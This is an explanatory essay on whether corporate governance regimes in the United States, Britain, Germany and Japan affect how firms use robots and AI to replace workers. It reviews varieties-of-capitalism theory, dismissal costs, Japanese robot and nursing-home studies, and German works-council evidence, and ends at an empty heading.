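# Do national corporate governance regimes shape whether firms use AI to replace workers?

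## How corporate governance could affect the decision to replace workers

A corporate governance regime is the set of laws and customs that determine who controls a country's companies and whose interests those companies serve. In the United States and Britain, shareholders have most of the control, and they elect the board that appoints the managers. German law gives employees of larger companies seats on the supervisory board alongside shareholders' representatives. For decades, Japanese companies were run by managers who had spent their whole careers at the company and were strongly committed to its long-serving staff.

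Companies in all of these countries can now buy artificial intelligence (AI) that does part of the work of programmers, clerks and customer-service staff. They can then dismiss the workers, move them to other work, wait for them to retire, or keep them and sell more. Who makes that choice and how much each option costs vary from country to country. Several of the forces that protect workers in Germany or Japan also give firms there a reason to automate, so theory does not predict a simple split in which shareholder-led firms replace workers and other firms do not.

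### Liberal and coordinated market economies

In *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), the political economists Hall and Soskice gave what became the standard account of how these national differences fit together. They looked at five problems that every firm has to solve: bargaining over wages, finding skilled people, raising money, dealing with other firms, and getting its own employees to cooperate. They use "corporate governance" only for the third, the terms on which investors supply money and secure a return. The definition above also includes the seats and powers that employees hold.

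In a liberal market economy, such as the United States or Britain, firms rely mainly on stock markets, easy hiring and firing, and short contracts. The terms on which a large firm can raise money depend heavily on its share price, and a low price exposes it to a hostile takeover, in which a buyer acquires the company against its managers' wishes. Top managers' pay often rises with earnings or the share price. These managers usually have sole control of the firm, including the freedom to hire and fire.

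In a coordinated market economy, firms rely more on long-term owners, negotiated wages and lasting employment. Hall and Soskice took Germany as their main case. German firms had access to patient capital, meaning finance from owners or banks willing to wait years for returns. Investors could be patient because cross-shareholdings, industry associations and close ties with suppliers kept them informed about what was going on inside the firm. Managers needed a supervisory board to agree to major decisions, and works councils (bodies elected by a workplace's employees) had a say over layoffs.

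Hall and Soskice illustrated their theory with a small piece of evidence about exchange rates. When a country's currency rises, its exports become more expensive abroad. British firms tended to pass the increase on to customers and protect their profits, while German firms tended to hold their prices and accept lower profits to keep their market share. Hall and Soskice explained this by finance and labour together. British firms need current profits to keep their investors and can lay off staff if sales fall, whereas German firms can accept low profits for a while and find layoffs difficult. If firms respond so differently to a change in the exchange rate, they may well respond differently to AI that could replace workers.

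The main criticism of the typology is that countries within each group differ from one another and change over time. Hall and Soskice conceded part of this from the start. They classed six large economies as liberal and ten as coordinated, and left another six, including France and Italy, in ambiguous positions. They also described large differences between Germany and Japan. German firms coordinate within industries, so apprentices learn skills that other firms in the same trade can use. Japanese firms coordinate within families of companies that cut across industries, so workers learn skills that are worth most inside the family. In return, large Japanese firms offered many of these workers lifetime employment. A Japanese worker who is dismissed from such a job therefore loses more than a German worker would, though both countries are classed as coordinated.

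Change over time is harder for the varieties of capitalism approach to explain. Critics complained that the approach was too static, that liberalisation had made its two categories obsolete, and that it explained institutions by their benefits to the economy. Hall and Thelen (2009) responded in *Institutional change in varieties of capitalism* that an institution lasts only as long as powerful groups, usually including some employers, keep finding it useful and defending it. German employers, for example, loudly opposed the laws of the 1950s that strengthened labour on the shop floor, but they then built a strategy of expensive, high-quality production around those laws, and most large manufacturers came to support works councils.

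This rescues the theory but weakens any forecast based on it. If employers support works councils because their production methods depend on skilled and cooperative staff, a technology that reduces the need for such staff could erode that support. The labels are therefore useful for describing where a country starts but a poor guide to where it will be in ten years.

### Dismissal, attrition and reduced hiring

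Labour substitution means using a machine or software for work that a person did or would have been hired to do. A firm can do this in three ways. It can dismiss workers, leave posts empty when people quit or retire (attrition), or reduce hiring by not creating junior posts that it would have opened a few years earlier.

A governance regime may block one form of replacement, such as dismissal, and encourage another, such as leaving vacancies unfilled. A law that makes dismissal expensive doesn't make it more expensive to leave a vacancy unfilled. A firm that loses 4% of its staff each year and replaces nobody is about 18% smaller after five years, without a single layoff. Dismissal hurts workers already employed when the technology arrives, while reduced hiring hurts entrants, who are looking for their first job in the firm or the trade. Entrants can't vote for the works council, have no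 seniority to appeal to, and aren't counted in announcements of job cuts. Layoff figures alone can therefore understate the harm to a country's workers.

Some firms automate a task and keep the worker. Gingrich and Wu (2024), in *Comparative political economy of technology adoption*, describe a visit by their colleague Suzanne Berger to a German factory where a robotic device let one person do tasks that had previously taken two. The firm moved the displaced workers to other tasks and laid nobody off, and the people Berger spoke to liked the machine because it made the work less tiring. Researchers who counted robots and dismissals at this factory would find automation without layoffs, but they would not learn whether the firm later hired fewer people.

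### Forces that pull in opposite directions

National rules most obviously affect the decision through dismissal costs. Employment protection raises these costs through laws and court doctrine that make dismissal slow, expensive or open to legal challenge. Codetermination, the employees' legal right to take part in company decisions, lets workers who stand to lose from replacement bargain for retraining, higher severance pay or more time. Both employment protection and codetermination should therefore reduce layoffs.

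The effect of strict dismissal laws on technology adoption is less certain. *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (Canton, 2026) models firms that must reorganise their staff to use a new technology. The cost of reorganising raises the productivity a firm needs for adoption to be profitable. Some firms that adopt then employ more people, and others employ fewer. Some very productive large firms sensibly choose not to adopt, because their restructuring costs grow with their size. In this model, strict dismissal laws can prevent adoption altogether, which saves some jobs and stops others from being created.

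Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, note that job protection slows changes to the workforce and makes it riskier to try a technology whose returns are uncertain, but can also encourage the training a firm needs to use AI well. Employers have more reason to train workers they expect to stay. TUAC (2026), the trade unions' advisory committee at the OECD, similarly argues that high staff turnover may hinder technologies that depend on experience and tacit (unwritten) knowledge.

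Where unions and employers negotiate pay for a whole industry, they often raise the lowest wages, and every rise in pay increases what a firm saves by using a machine. Gingrich and Wu argue that the same kind of bargaining gives firms an incentive to buy technology that makes skilled workers more productive, because it keeps wages high and the gap between top and bottom pay small. The two claims are compatible because a small pay gap makes the least productive workers expensive relative to what they produce and the most skilled workers cheap. A firm therefore gains by replacing the least productive workers and giving the most skilled ones better tools.

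Patient capital could either protect workers or help firms replace them. Hall and Soskice wrote that it lets firms keep skilled workers through a downturn and invest in projects that pay off only in the long run. An expensive automation project is that kind of investment. They also pointed out that established companies in liberal economies can raise money for long-term projects, and that firms often fund most of their activity from past profits, so countries don't divide neatly into those with long-term money and those with short-term money. They thought the rules on hostile takeovers mattered more. The claim that German firms demand lower returns than American ones is therefore an assumption that needs to be checked.

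### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a worker earns 40,000 a year. A machine that does the same job costs 25,000 a year to lease and run, so it saves the firm 15,000 a year. The firm looks three years ahead. It values money that arrives later less than money today, and its discount rate expresses how much less. At a discount rate of 10%, the saving is worth

15,000/1.10 + 15,000/1.10² + 15,000/1.10³ ≈ 37,300.

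At 5%, the same calculation gives about 40,800. The impatient firm uses 10% and the patient firm uses 5%. Each replaces the worker if the saving is worth more than the cost of ending the job.

| Situation (all figures invented) | Cost of ending the job | Impatient firm (saving worth 37,300) | Patient firm (saving worth 40,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal is cheap | 5,000 | Replaces | Replaces |
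| Dismissal is costly | 40,000 | Keeps the worker | Replaces |
| The worker retires | 0 | Replaces | Replaces |

In the middle row, where dismissal is costly, only the patient firm replaces the worker, contrary to the usual intuition. It does so because it gives more weight to savings in the second and third years. Its gain is small, though, and any discount rate above roughly 6% would reverse its decision. A higher wage could also lead the impatient firm to replace the worker. If a pay settlement adds 2,000 a year to the wage, the annual saving rises to 17,000, which is worth about 42,300 to that firm and is enough to change its decision.

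The bottom row has no dismissal cost, so the two firms don't differ there. For applicants, rules that protect existing employees from dismissal can be a disadvantage, because they make hiring riskier. Suppose the firm sees a one-in-four chance that it will have to dismiss a new recruit, at a cost of 40,000. Hiring then carries an expected extra cost of up to 10,000, which the machine does not.

Real dismissal costs cover a far wider range than 5,000 to 40,000. Coatanlem and Coste (2025), in *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity*, examined about 250 restructuring plans at listed companies. Where the accounts allowed it, they divided the staff-related cost by the number of layoffs and then by the company's average salary. For example, the German chipmaker Infineon reported €140 million for 500 layoffs, or €280,000 each, which is about 50 months of average pay. They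 found that a layoff cost an average of 38 months of pay in France, 31 in Germany, 18 in Britain, 10 in Sweden, 7 in the United States and 3.3 in Denmark.

For the hypothetical worker earning 40,000 a year, the American figure is about 23,000, and both firms would replace the worker. The German figure is about 103,000, and neither firm would do so over a three-year period. The machine would have to save 15,000 a year for nearly nine years for the patient firm to break even, and for more than twelve years for the impatient firm. The difference in break-even time between patient and impatient owners therefore grows as dismissal becomes more expensive.

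These averages are uncertain because they cover only listed companies and plans with at least 100 layoffs, and the samples are small, with 18 plans in Germany and 10 in Denmark. Several Danish companies reported no restructuring cost, and Coatanlem and Coste counted those plans as costing nothing, which may make Denmark's average too low. They also campaign for looser dismissal rules for high earners. Even so, differences this large are unlikely to be an artefact, and they do not follow the division between liberal and coordinated economies. Dismissal costs less in coordinated Denmark than in the liberal United States, and more in liberal Britain than in coordinated Sweden.

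### So-so automation

The effect on workers as a group depends heavily on how good the machine is, which the example ignores by treating every saving alike. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a set of tasks, some done by machines and others by people. In the simplest version of their model, workers' share of income equals the share of tasks that people still perform. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, so labour's share always falls. They call this the displacement effect. The productivity effect works against it, because cheaper production raises output and therefore the demand for people in the remaining tasks.

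Total wages equal the value a firm or an economy adds multiplied by labour's share of it. If automation cuts that share from 60% to 57% (invented figures again), value added must grow by more than 5.3% for total wages to rise. A machine that greatly improves production can achieve that growth, but one only slightly better than the worker it replaced cannot, especially if that worker was low-paid. *Automation and New Tasks* therefore claims that "so-so technologies", which displace workers while raising productivity only a little, threaten jobs more than brilliant ones do. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Acemoglu gave the example of Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant, which led to delays and malfunctions and which Elon Musk later admitted was a mistake.

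Governance can affect the decision by changing who pays for displacement. A firm that can dismiss workers cheaply leaves most of the cost to them and to taxpayers. If it has to pay severance, retrain staff or persuade a board that includes employees, it bears more of the cost itself and should reject machines that are barely profitable. For example, a saving of 1,500 a year over three years is worth about 3,700 to the impatient firm and 4,100 to the patient one, so a dismissal cost of 5,000 would deter both from adopting a machine that saves that amount. Both would still adopt the machine that saves 15,000.

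If this is right, countries where firms bear displacement costs should see less so-so automation and larger productivity gains for each job lost. But the argument fails when a worker retires, because the firm then has no dismissal cost and a saving of 1,500 a year is enough reason to automate the job. Firms can therefore still adopt so-so automation through attrition.

### Why comparisons between countries settle little

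Evidence is mixed on whether stricter dismissal laws lead firms to use more industrial robots. In *Labor Services At Will*, Presidente (2017) studied 14 countries and 18 sectors, comparing robot investment before and after labour reforms with investment in countries that did not reform. Stricter dismissal rules were associated with more robot investment, especially in sectors where demand fluctuates sharply. Presidente argues that this is because a firm can switch off a robot in a slump but must keep paying a worker it cannot dismiss. Some of these robots replace no one, Presidente adds, because they do work that firms had been too cautious to hire anyone for.

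Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2023) found in *Robots and labor regulation* that stricter statutory employment protection was associated with fewer robots across 19 Western countries between 2006 and 2016. They had argued on the Oxford Law Blogs (2021) that firing costs make investment in robots riskier.

The findings of a third study are closer to Presidente's. Manera and Uccioli (2024), in *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption*, studied manufacturing in 18 European countries. Five of them, including Germany, sharply loosened their rules on temporary work between 2000 and 2016. After these reforms, the share of innovating firms that introduced new products rose by 10 percentage points, and the share that changed only their production methods, often to cut labour costs, fell by 10 points. Total innovation hardly changed. Rigid rules had apparently encouraged firms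 to save labour. But new production methods include many kinds of software and equipment, and the reforms concerned temporary contracts rather than the dismissal of permanent staff, so the study does not refute Traverso and colleagues' result.

Researchers cannot agree on whether a single law's effect is positive or negative, and the effect of corporate governance is even harder to isolate. Hall and Soskice argued that this is because institutions reinforce one another. For example, a firm can promise lasting employment more easily when its investors do not demand profits every quarter. Countries' financial systems and job protections should therefore tend to match, and when Hall and Soskice plotted the size of stock markets against the strictness of job protection, the countries did form clusters. This supports their theory, but it also means that anybody who compares Germany with the United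 States is comparing finance, dismissal law, wage bargaining and training all at once, and cannot tell which made the difference. The contrast between British and German exporters has the same problem, since Hall and Soskice had to use finance and layoffs together to explain it.

Countries with different governance regimes also differ in other ways that could affect automation. Their populations age at different speeds, and Cette and colleagues found AI adoption weaker in European industries where either young workers or those over 50 predominate. Friel, in *The Future of Work in Diverse Economic Systems*, applies Hall and Soskice's typology to AI and argues that the United States is more exposed than Germany because American firms have standardised more of their tasks, which makes them easier to automate. If so, American firms could replace more people even with German boards. Presidente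 adds that governments often reform labour law and innovation policy together, and that automation may itself prompt the reforms. Only sixteen countries fit the two types at all, too few for any statistical method to separate so many overlapping causes with confidence.

Gingrich and Wu compared how manufacturing workers in western Europe rated their own jobs. They expected better ratings in countries with coordinated wage bargaining, and found them in the Nordic countries. But workers in Germany, Austria and Belgium, which also have coordinated bargaining, reported less skill and discretion in their work than workers in France, Britain and Ireland. Gingrich and Wu acknowledge that the test was rough, and it included no direct measure of technology. The result still counts against inferring how workers will fare from a country's type alone.

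Comparisons within a country avoid much of this. Two German companies face the same dismissal law, the same ageing population and often the same wage agreement. If one has employee directors (board members chosen by its employees) because it is just above a legal size threshold, and the other has none because it is just below, a difference in how they automate is hard to attribute to anything else. Comparing a company before and after a change of owner offers a similar test, although buyers may pick firms that were about to cut jobs anyway. But if patient owners protect jobs only where unions and courts push the same way, comparing two firms in one country will not show this, because both face the same unions and courts. Comparisons within a country still deserve more weight than comparisons of national averages, because they hold constant most of the differences between countries such as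 Germany and the United States.

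## Japan: industrial robots from 1978 to 2017

Japanese factories installed industrial robots in large numbers during the 1980s, while the country's big companies avoided dismissing regular staff. If a governance regime that favours long-serving employees changes how firms automate, the effect should be visible in Japan. The best available estimates link cheaper robots to more jobs there, but it is much less clear that governance was the reason.

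### The large Japanese firm

In the decades after the Second World War, a large Japanese company typically relied on one "main bank", which lent to it, held some of its shares and often stepped in when it got into trouble. Banks, suppliers and customers also held shares in one another and seldom sold them, so hostile takeovers were very rare. Outside shareholders therefore had few ways to force the career managers who ran these companies to cut staff to raise profits.

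Regular employees joined from school or university and expected to stay until they retired. Koshiro (1984), in *Lifetime employment in Japan*, called this a "gentlemen's agreement" that neither statute nor union contract guaranteed. The arrangement worked best in a growing company, which could keep and promote everyone. Koshiro argued that large Japanese firms therefore cared more about growth than about raising their return on investment.

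Growth stopped after the oil crisis of 1973–74, and most major firms shrank without dismissing regular staff. They cut overtime, laid off temporary workers, stopped recruiting, left vacancies open and moved people to other plants or subsidiaries. Some shipbuilders and petrochemical firms paid people to leave, and more than 10,000 workers left Mitsubishi Heavy Industries over the following years. Firms then hired cheaper part-timers to fill gaps. Lifetime employment protected the regular staff of large companies, while temporary workers and job seekers bore much of the burden.

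The courts reinforced this pattern by requiring employers to justify dismissals with notice, which no Japanese statute did at the time. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that a dismissal is void, as an abuse of the employer's right to dismiss, if it lacks objectively reasonable grounds and is not socially acceptable. For layoffs on economic grounds, lower courts came to consider whether the company needed to cut staff, tried to avoid dismissals, chose people fairly, and consulted the workforce. Parliament wrote the Supreme Court's general rule into statute in 2003. A company can show that it tried to avoid dismissals partly by halting recruitment, so the doctrine to some extent protects existing employees at the expense of job seekers.

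Japanese unions were also tied to individual companies. Even the national car workers' union was built up from separate company unions, as Nomura describes in *Organization and Activities of the Japanese Enterprise Union*. A union of this kind has little reason to defend welding as a trade if the company will find its welders other work. In *How are Japanese unions responding to microelectronics-based automation?*, Klay (1987) reported a survey of 554 unions in which 53.6% generally favoured the new technology, 36.6% thought it unavoidable and 2% opposed it. The unions still expected surplus labour to be the biggest problem the technology would cause. The electrical workers' federation told its member unions to block any plan that would directly reduce staff.

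### Nissan's agreement of 1983

On 1 March 1983 Nissan signed an agreement with its union on new technology. According to Klay, the company promised to consult the union before introducing new machines, to train the workers affected and to protect their health and safety. It also promised not to lay off, dismiss or downgrade workers because of the technology. Japan's national union federations then used the agreement as a model for their own guidelines.

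Koshiro described the introduction of robots at a car maker identified only as "X Motor Co." The company was almost certainly Nissan, which signed an agreement on the same terms in the same month. By 1981 it had 730 robots, 90% of them for welding. It had bought them largely to do heavy, dangerous and monotonous work for which few people were available. A welding robot cost about 12 million yen, and a welder earned about 5 million a year. Each robot did the work of 1.4 people over two shifts (0.7 per shift), so it saved about 7 million yen a year and paid for itself in less than two years.

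On these figures, the robots did the work of about 1,022 people, or 1.8% of the company's workforce. Employment in the body shops fell by 4%, but about the same share of workers retired, so the company had to transfer few people, if any. It moved about 100 workers to new lines that used robots, and the robot makers trained maintenance and operating staff, who learned to program the machines. Rising car sales later brought back some of the body-shop jobs. The company's output had grown by 186% between 1970 and 1980, fast enough that it could find other work for a few hundred welders.

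*Nissan*, a critical report from the company's Zama plant by the journalist Shorrock (1983), describes a harsher experience for workers. Ichiro Saga, a sociologist who studied the company, told Shorrock that as many as 70% of workers at another plant, Murayama, had been temporarily reassigned at least once. Nissan had moved many skilled and older workers to other factories or to less skilled jobs, and had laid off a few. Saga thought the union leader wanted the agreement to protect his own power, which rested on older members in minor administrative posts that automation threatened. To get the company to sign, the leader had ordered assembly lines to stop several times without telling the workers why.

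Most of these transfers came before the agreement, so they do not show that Nissan broke its promise. But the agreement did not protect people outside the company. In 1983 Nissan hired fewer than half its usual number of school and college leavers. Domestic sales were weak and fewer employees were quitting, so robots may have contributed little to the drop. In 1993, when Nissan was winding down car production at Zama, the Japan Institute of Labour's *Japan Labor Bulletin* carried a special report on the relocation of the workers.

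### Measuring the effect of cheaper robots

Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots and Employment*, studied the whole of Japan from 1978 to 2017 and concluded that falling robot prices increased both the number of robots and the number of jobs. Their detailed estimates appear in their 2022 manuscript of the same title.

Comparing robot purchases with employment can mislead, because a car maker whose sales are booming will buy robots and hire people at the same time, even if the robots themselves destroy jobs. The three economists therefore looked for something that changed the cost of robots without directly changing the demand for workers. They used robot prices, which they calculated from surveys by the Japan Robot Association, a trade body. The surveys record the number and value of the robots the association's members shipped, which industry bought them and what task they performed.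 Dividing value by number gives an average price for each type of robot in each period.

Welding robots became steadily cheaper as makers replaced hydraulic drives with electric motors and improved the controls, while the price of assembly robots fell much less. In 1978–82, welding robots made up 46% of robot spending in the transport machinery industry, which includes cars, but only 3% in the electrical machinery industry, where assembly robots made up 76%. The economists used these early shares as weights to calculate a robot price for each industry, so a 10% fall in the price of welding robots alone lowers the transport industry's robot price by about 4.8% and the electrical industry's by about 0.3%.

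The main equation relates employment in an industry to that industry's robot price. It controls for permanent differences in employment between industries and for nationwide booms and slumps in each period. It also controls for the age, sex and education of the workforce, for imports and production abroad, and for investment in software, research and similar assets. The data cover 13 industries over eight five-year periods, for 104 observations.

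### Results by industry

When robot prices fell by 1% for an industry, the industry used 1.54% more robots and employed 0.44% more people. In an early draft, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2020) combined the two results and reported that a 1% rise in robots caused by lower prices went with 0.28% more employment. The 2022 manuscript omits that figure, but its estimates imply it (0.437 / 1.542 = 0.28).

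The gains were similar for all workers and for women alone, for school leavers and graduates, and for workers under 35 and over 50. The economists attribute the gains to scale, arguing that cheaper robots cut costs and prices, and that sales grew enough for Acemoglu and Restrepo's productivity effect to outweigh the displacement effect. The output and price data support this explanation. A 1% fall in robot prices was associated with 0.62% more real output and, when the economists excluded electrical machinery because its price data are unreliable, with product prices about 0.26% lower.

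| How the estimate was made | Change in employment when robot prices fall by 1% |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | +0.44% |
| Using prices paid by other industries | +0.53% |
| Using prices paid by foreign buyers | +0.41% |
| Leaving out electrical and transport machinery | +0.83% |
| Leaving out the years 2013–17 | +0.22%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Leaving out 2008–17 | +0.11%, not distinguishable from zero |
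| Adjusting prices for better robots | +0.02% to +0.04% |

The second, third and fourth rows report checks for the possibility that big buyers, such as car makers, could influence robot prices. The result holds in all three.

The last three rows are more troubling. Robots improved a great deal over 40 years, so their quality-adjusted price fell faster than their invoice price. A 1% fall in the adjusted price should therefore have a smaller effect, but the estimate is less than a tenth of the main one. Without the last period, the data no longer show a clear effect on jobs, even though Japan's stock of robots per worker rose fastest in the 1980s and then levelled off or declined.

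The equation removes nationwide changes, so it measures only whether industries with cheaper robots grew relative to other industries. Like any comparison between industries, it cannot show whether Japan as a whole had more jobs than it would have had without robots.

### Results by region

The economists then compared commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. They estimated each zone's robot exposure from its mix of industries, tracked changes over 15 years, and used only the growth in robots that falling prices could explain. One more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with 1.9% more employment. The manuscript's introduction gives 2.2%, the figure in the 2020 draft. Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparable estimate for the United States is a fall of about 1.6%.

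The Japanese estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from just above zero to nearly 4%. Manufacturing employment rose by 5.9%, while employment in services did not clearly change. Average working hours fell by 1.9% and hourly wages rose by 4.0%, so people who kept or found jobs in these areas seem to have done well. Wages also rose for workers aged 50 and over, but their employment did not clearly change.

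Population grew by about 1.8%, almost as much as employment, so the share of people in work hardly changed. Robots may have drawn people to industrial areas or kept them from leaving, which is good for those areas but does not mean that more Japanese people had jobs.

### Was it governance?

The study does not measure governance. Its data don't show who owned a company, which bank lent to it, whether it had a union or how easily it could dismiss workers. All 13 industries operated under the same national law, so the study cannot compare Japanese firms under different regimes.

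The economists argue that employment practices helped Japan adopt robots early. Workers with secure jobs, pay that rose with seniority and bonuses tied to company profits had less to fear from a robot and something to gain from it. The company could move a welder to another job, whereas a Western union organised by occupation might have objected. Japan did not start with better robots, since Kawasaki licensed the technology from the American firm Unimation in 1968 and built Japan's first industrial robot the following year.

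The evidence for this argument is thin. It consists mainly of a 1982 newspaper interview with the head of a machine-tool company and interviews in 2021 with managers and officers at three Japanese robot manufacturers, who all gave the same explanation for events 40 years earlier. Japan's lead over other countries is also uncertain, because the international data in the study begin only in 1993. Deutsch (1986), in *International experiences with technological change*, wrote that Sweden then led the world in robots per head. Swedish workers also had considerable job security, but their unions were not company unions. If Deutsch was right, secure jobs may help to explain early adoption, but early adoption does not require company unions.

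Patient capital does not seem to have been necessary either. X Motor recovered the cost of its robots in less than two years, so shareholders who wanted quick returns would also have supported the purchase. If governance mattered at the company, it affected what happened to the welders afterwards. Even then, retirements and rapid growth avoided many of the layoffs that a promise of lifetime employment would otherwise have had to prevent.

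The evidence now points to domestic sales, rather than exports, as the explanation for the increased hiring. In the 2022 manuscript, domestic sales grew by 0.83% for each 1% fall in robot prices, while exports showed no clear growth, though the export estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase. In the 2020 draft, Adachi and colleagues had suggested that cheaper robots helped Japan's car and electronics industries to export more and therefore to hire more. Exports did matter to some factories, such as Nissan's Zama plant, which exported more than 60% of its vehicles. Adachi and colleagues repeated the suggestion in a 2021 summary for general readers on the website of RIETI, a Japanese research institute, where they also stressed that Japan made nearly all its own robots.

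The economists argue that if robots created jobs mainly through domestic sales, the effect need not be limited to exporters like Japan. By the same reasoning, it need not depend on Japanese governance. An American manufacturer that cut its prices and sold much more would also need more workers.

More recent evidence from individual firms fits the scale explanation. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) found in *Robots on Sale* that firms eligible for a tax credit on new equipment bought more robots. Firms that adopted robots did not cut their total staff, and they employed more people one to three years later. But firms often buy machines because they expect to grow, so some of that hiring might have happened anyway.

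### Nursing homes

Robots are used in Japanese nursing homes, which have no shareholders and hardly any spare labour to draw on. The homes are non-profit by law, the government fixes their prices, and they are nearly always full. Care work strains workers' backs and pays little more than the minimum wage, and the sector has about twice as many vacancies per applicant as the economy as a whole.

Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, studied 857 nursing homes in 2017, of which 26% used robots. The most common robots monitored residents and alerted staff if someone fell or left their bed. Others helped staff lift people. To separate the effect of robots from that of good management, the researchers used differences in how many robots each prefecture (regional government) planned to subsidise. They estimated that adopting robots led to 28% more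 care workers and 39% more nurses, and made homes much less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

All of the increase was among non-regular workers, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. The number of non-regular care workers at least doubled, while the number of regular staff showed no clear change. The survey did not record hours, so some homes may have hired two part-timers instead of one full-time worker. The estimates are also suspiciously large. A simple comparison of homes with and without robots, adjusted for their other characteristics, gives a difference of only about 4% in care workers, and it is hard to see why a bed monitor would lead a home that is already full to expand its staff by a quarter.

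In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025) followed homes over time and found the same pattern, again strongest for non-regular care workers. As robots took over specific tasks, staff spent more of their effort on personal care. Homes with robots also restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of pressure sores. Eggleston and colleagues, an overlapping team, describe these results as correlations.

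Neither study compares non-profit nursing homes with homes run for shareholders, so neither can show that non-profit ownership protected workers. A for-profit home with unfilled vacancies would also have little reason to dismiss carers. The studies do show that headcount can rise while work becomes less secure. The industry and regional figures for manufacturing would not reveal such a shift, because they count temporary workers and lifetime employees alike.

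## Germany: industrial robots and works councils

Germany allows a better test of governance than Japan because some German factories have a works council and others do not, while the same dismissal law applies to both. Economists can compare what happened to workers in each group after factories adopted robots. Councils seem to have helped existing workers keep their jobs and pay, mainly where those workers would have been easy to replace. Across Germany, most of the adjustment came from fewer young people starting careers in manufacturing.

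### Measuring exposure to robots

In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) studied how German workers fared between 1994 and 2014. They used the social security records of private-sector employees and divided Germany into 402 counties. Over those years, Germany went from almost two industrial robots per 1,000 workers to 7.6, nearly five times the American figure, according to the paper's first draft, *German Robots* (2017).

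Nobody had counted the robots in each county. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reports them only by country and industry. The economists therefore predicted each county's robot exposure from its mix of industries in 1994:

predicted exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of the county's workers × the robots it added nationally per 1,000 workers)

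Suppose a tenth of a county's workers make cars and the rest work in other industries. If carmakers add 100 robots per 1,000 workers and the other industries add one per 1,000, the county's exposure is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9 robots per 1,000 workers. The average county's actual exposure was 4.6. It was highest in Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi build cars.

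As in the Japanese study, the economists needed a source of robot adoption unrelated to domestic demand. They used robot purchases by the same industries in seven other European countries. A boom at German appliance makers should not lead Spanish ones to buy robots, whereas better robots should appeal to both. The method works less well if demand for an industry's products rises across Europe at once. The economists also controlled for the age, sex and education of each county's workforce, its mix of broad industries, its trade with China and eastern Europe, and its investment in computers and communications equipment.

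### Factory jobs and service jobs

For each extra robot per 1,000 workers, manufacturing employment fell by 0.47% and employment outside manufacturing rose by 0.72%. Total employment showed no clear change. Each robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2.0 more jobs elsewhere. A county with average exposure would have lost about 2% of its manufacturing jobs to robots in 20 years, compared with the almost 10% that the average county lost for all reasons.

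Nearly nine-tenths of the gain came in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security firms that work for other companies. Dauth and colleagues think that manufacturers whose robots made them more productive bought more of these services. They also mention that German companies were outsourcing more work in these years. If a carmaker hands a cleaning job to a contractor, the statistics show one job fewer in manufacturing and one more in services, though the same person may be doing the same work. Such outsourcing could account for some of the offset.

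Export demand may also matter. When the economists separated car-making robots from all others, the growth in service jobs came almost entirely from counties with car-making robots. They point out that Germany exports many cars, and that a firm gains more from higher productivity when its market is large. If they are right, the offsetting jobs depended a good deal on foreign demand for German cars, which German company law did not create.

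The estimates of both the loss and the gain are imprecise. Counties with similar industries tend to experience similar economic shocks, and once the economists accounted for this, they could not rule out a zero effect on either manufacturing or services. For 1994 to 2007 alone, the estimated loss in manufacturing was only 0.13% per robot. Most of the loss therefore appeared after 2007, and part of it may reflect differences in how the financial crisis affected industries.

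### Incumbents stayed and entrants went elsewhere

The table uses the same records to break down the change in manufacturing employment by group of workers, first for all counties and then separately for areas with above-average and below-average union membership rates in 1993.

| Effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers, as % of 1994 manufacturing jobs | All counties | Strong unions | Weak unions |
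|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 manufacturing workers still at the same plant | +0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| 1994 manufacturing workers now at another manufacturing plant | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| People who entered the labour market after 1994 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.42 |
| People from other sectors, other regions or out of work | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Total | −0.47 | −0.26 | −0.75 |

In counties more exposed to robots, more people stayed at the plant where they had worked in 1994. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for total job losses. Those who did leave were less likely to find work at another factory, so manufacturing employment among incumbents fell slightly, accounting for about a sixth of the total decline. More than half of the decline came from people who entered the labour market after 1994 and did not take manufacturing jobs. German manufacturers seem to have replaced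 labour mostly by hiring fewer newcomers.

Dauth and colleagues also followed about 720,000 manufacturing workers aged 22 to 44 in 1994. They compared workers at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots with workers at the 25th. Over 20 years, the more exposed workers spent 171 more days with their original employer but fewer days with other employers, so the two groups' total time in work hardly differed. The economists found no such pattern between 1978 and 1994 in the industries that later adopted many robots, which makes it less likely that these industries had always kept their staff longer.

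In the county figures, three-quarters of the extra retention came from workers who changed occupation but stayed at the same plant. Their new occupations generally paid more and were less routine. This resembles the transfer of welders at X Motor in Japan, although large German plants moved workers without a formal promise of lifetime employment.

However, machine operators with high exposure to robots earned less over the two decades than those with low exposure, by a total of about 41% of one year's pay. For the average manufacturing worker, the loss was much smaller and could have been zero.

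*Adjusting to Robots*, the slides for a 2018 talk, attributes the retention of workers to the cost of firing them. A German firm that wants to dismiss someone has to argue that it has no other job for them, which is hard when the firm is doing well, so retraining can cost less. This effect comes from employment protection, so it would also occur in a company without a works council or employee directors. County-level data cannot separate it from the effect of codetermination.

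It is also unclear whether young people were worse off. They started work in services when an earlier generation would have started in a factory, rather than losing jobs they already held. New entrants are estimated to have gained more jobs in services than they missed in manufacturing. Young people in exposed counties also studied more. For each extra robot per 1,000 workers, the share of workers under 30 with a university degree rose by 0.11 percentage points and the share with an apprenticeship fell by 0.09 points. Dauth and colleagues think young people may even have gained in the long run, but did not compare entrants' lifetime earnings.

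The shift away from apprenticeships is small, but it could weaken German employers' support for works councils over time.

### Claims missing from the published study

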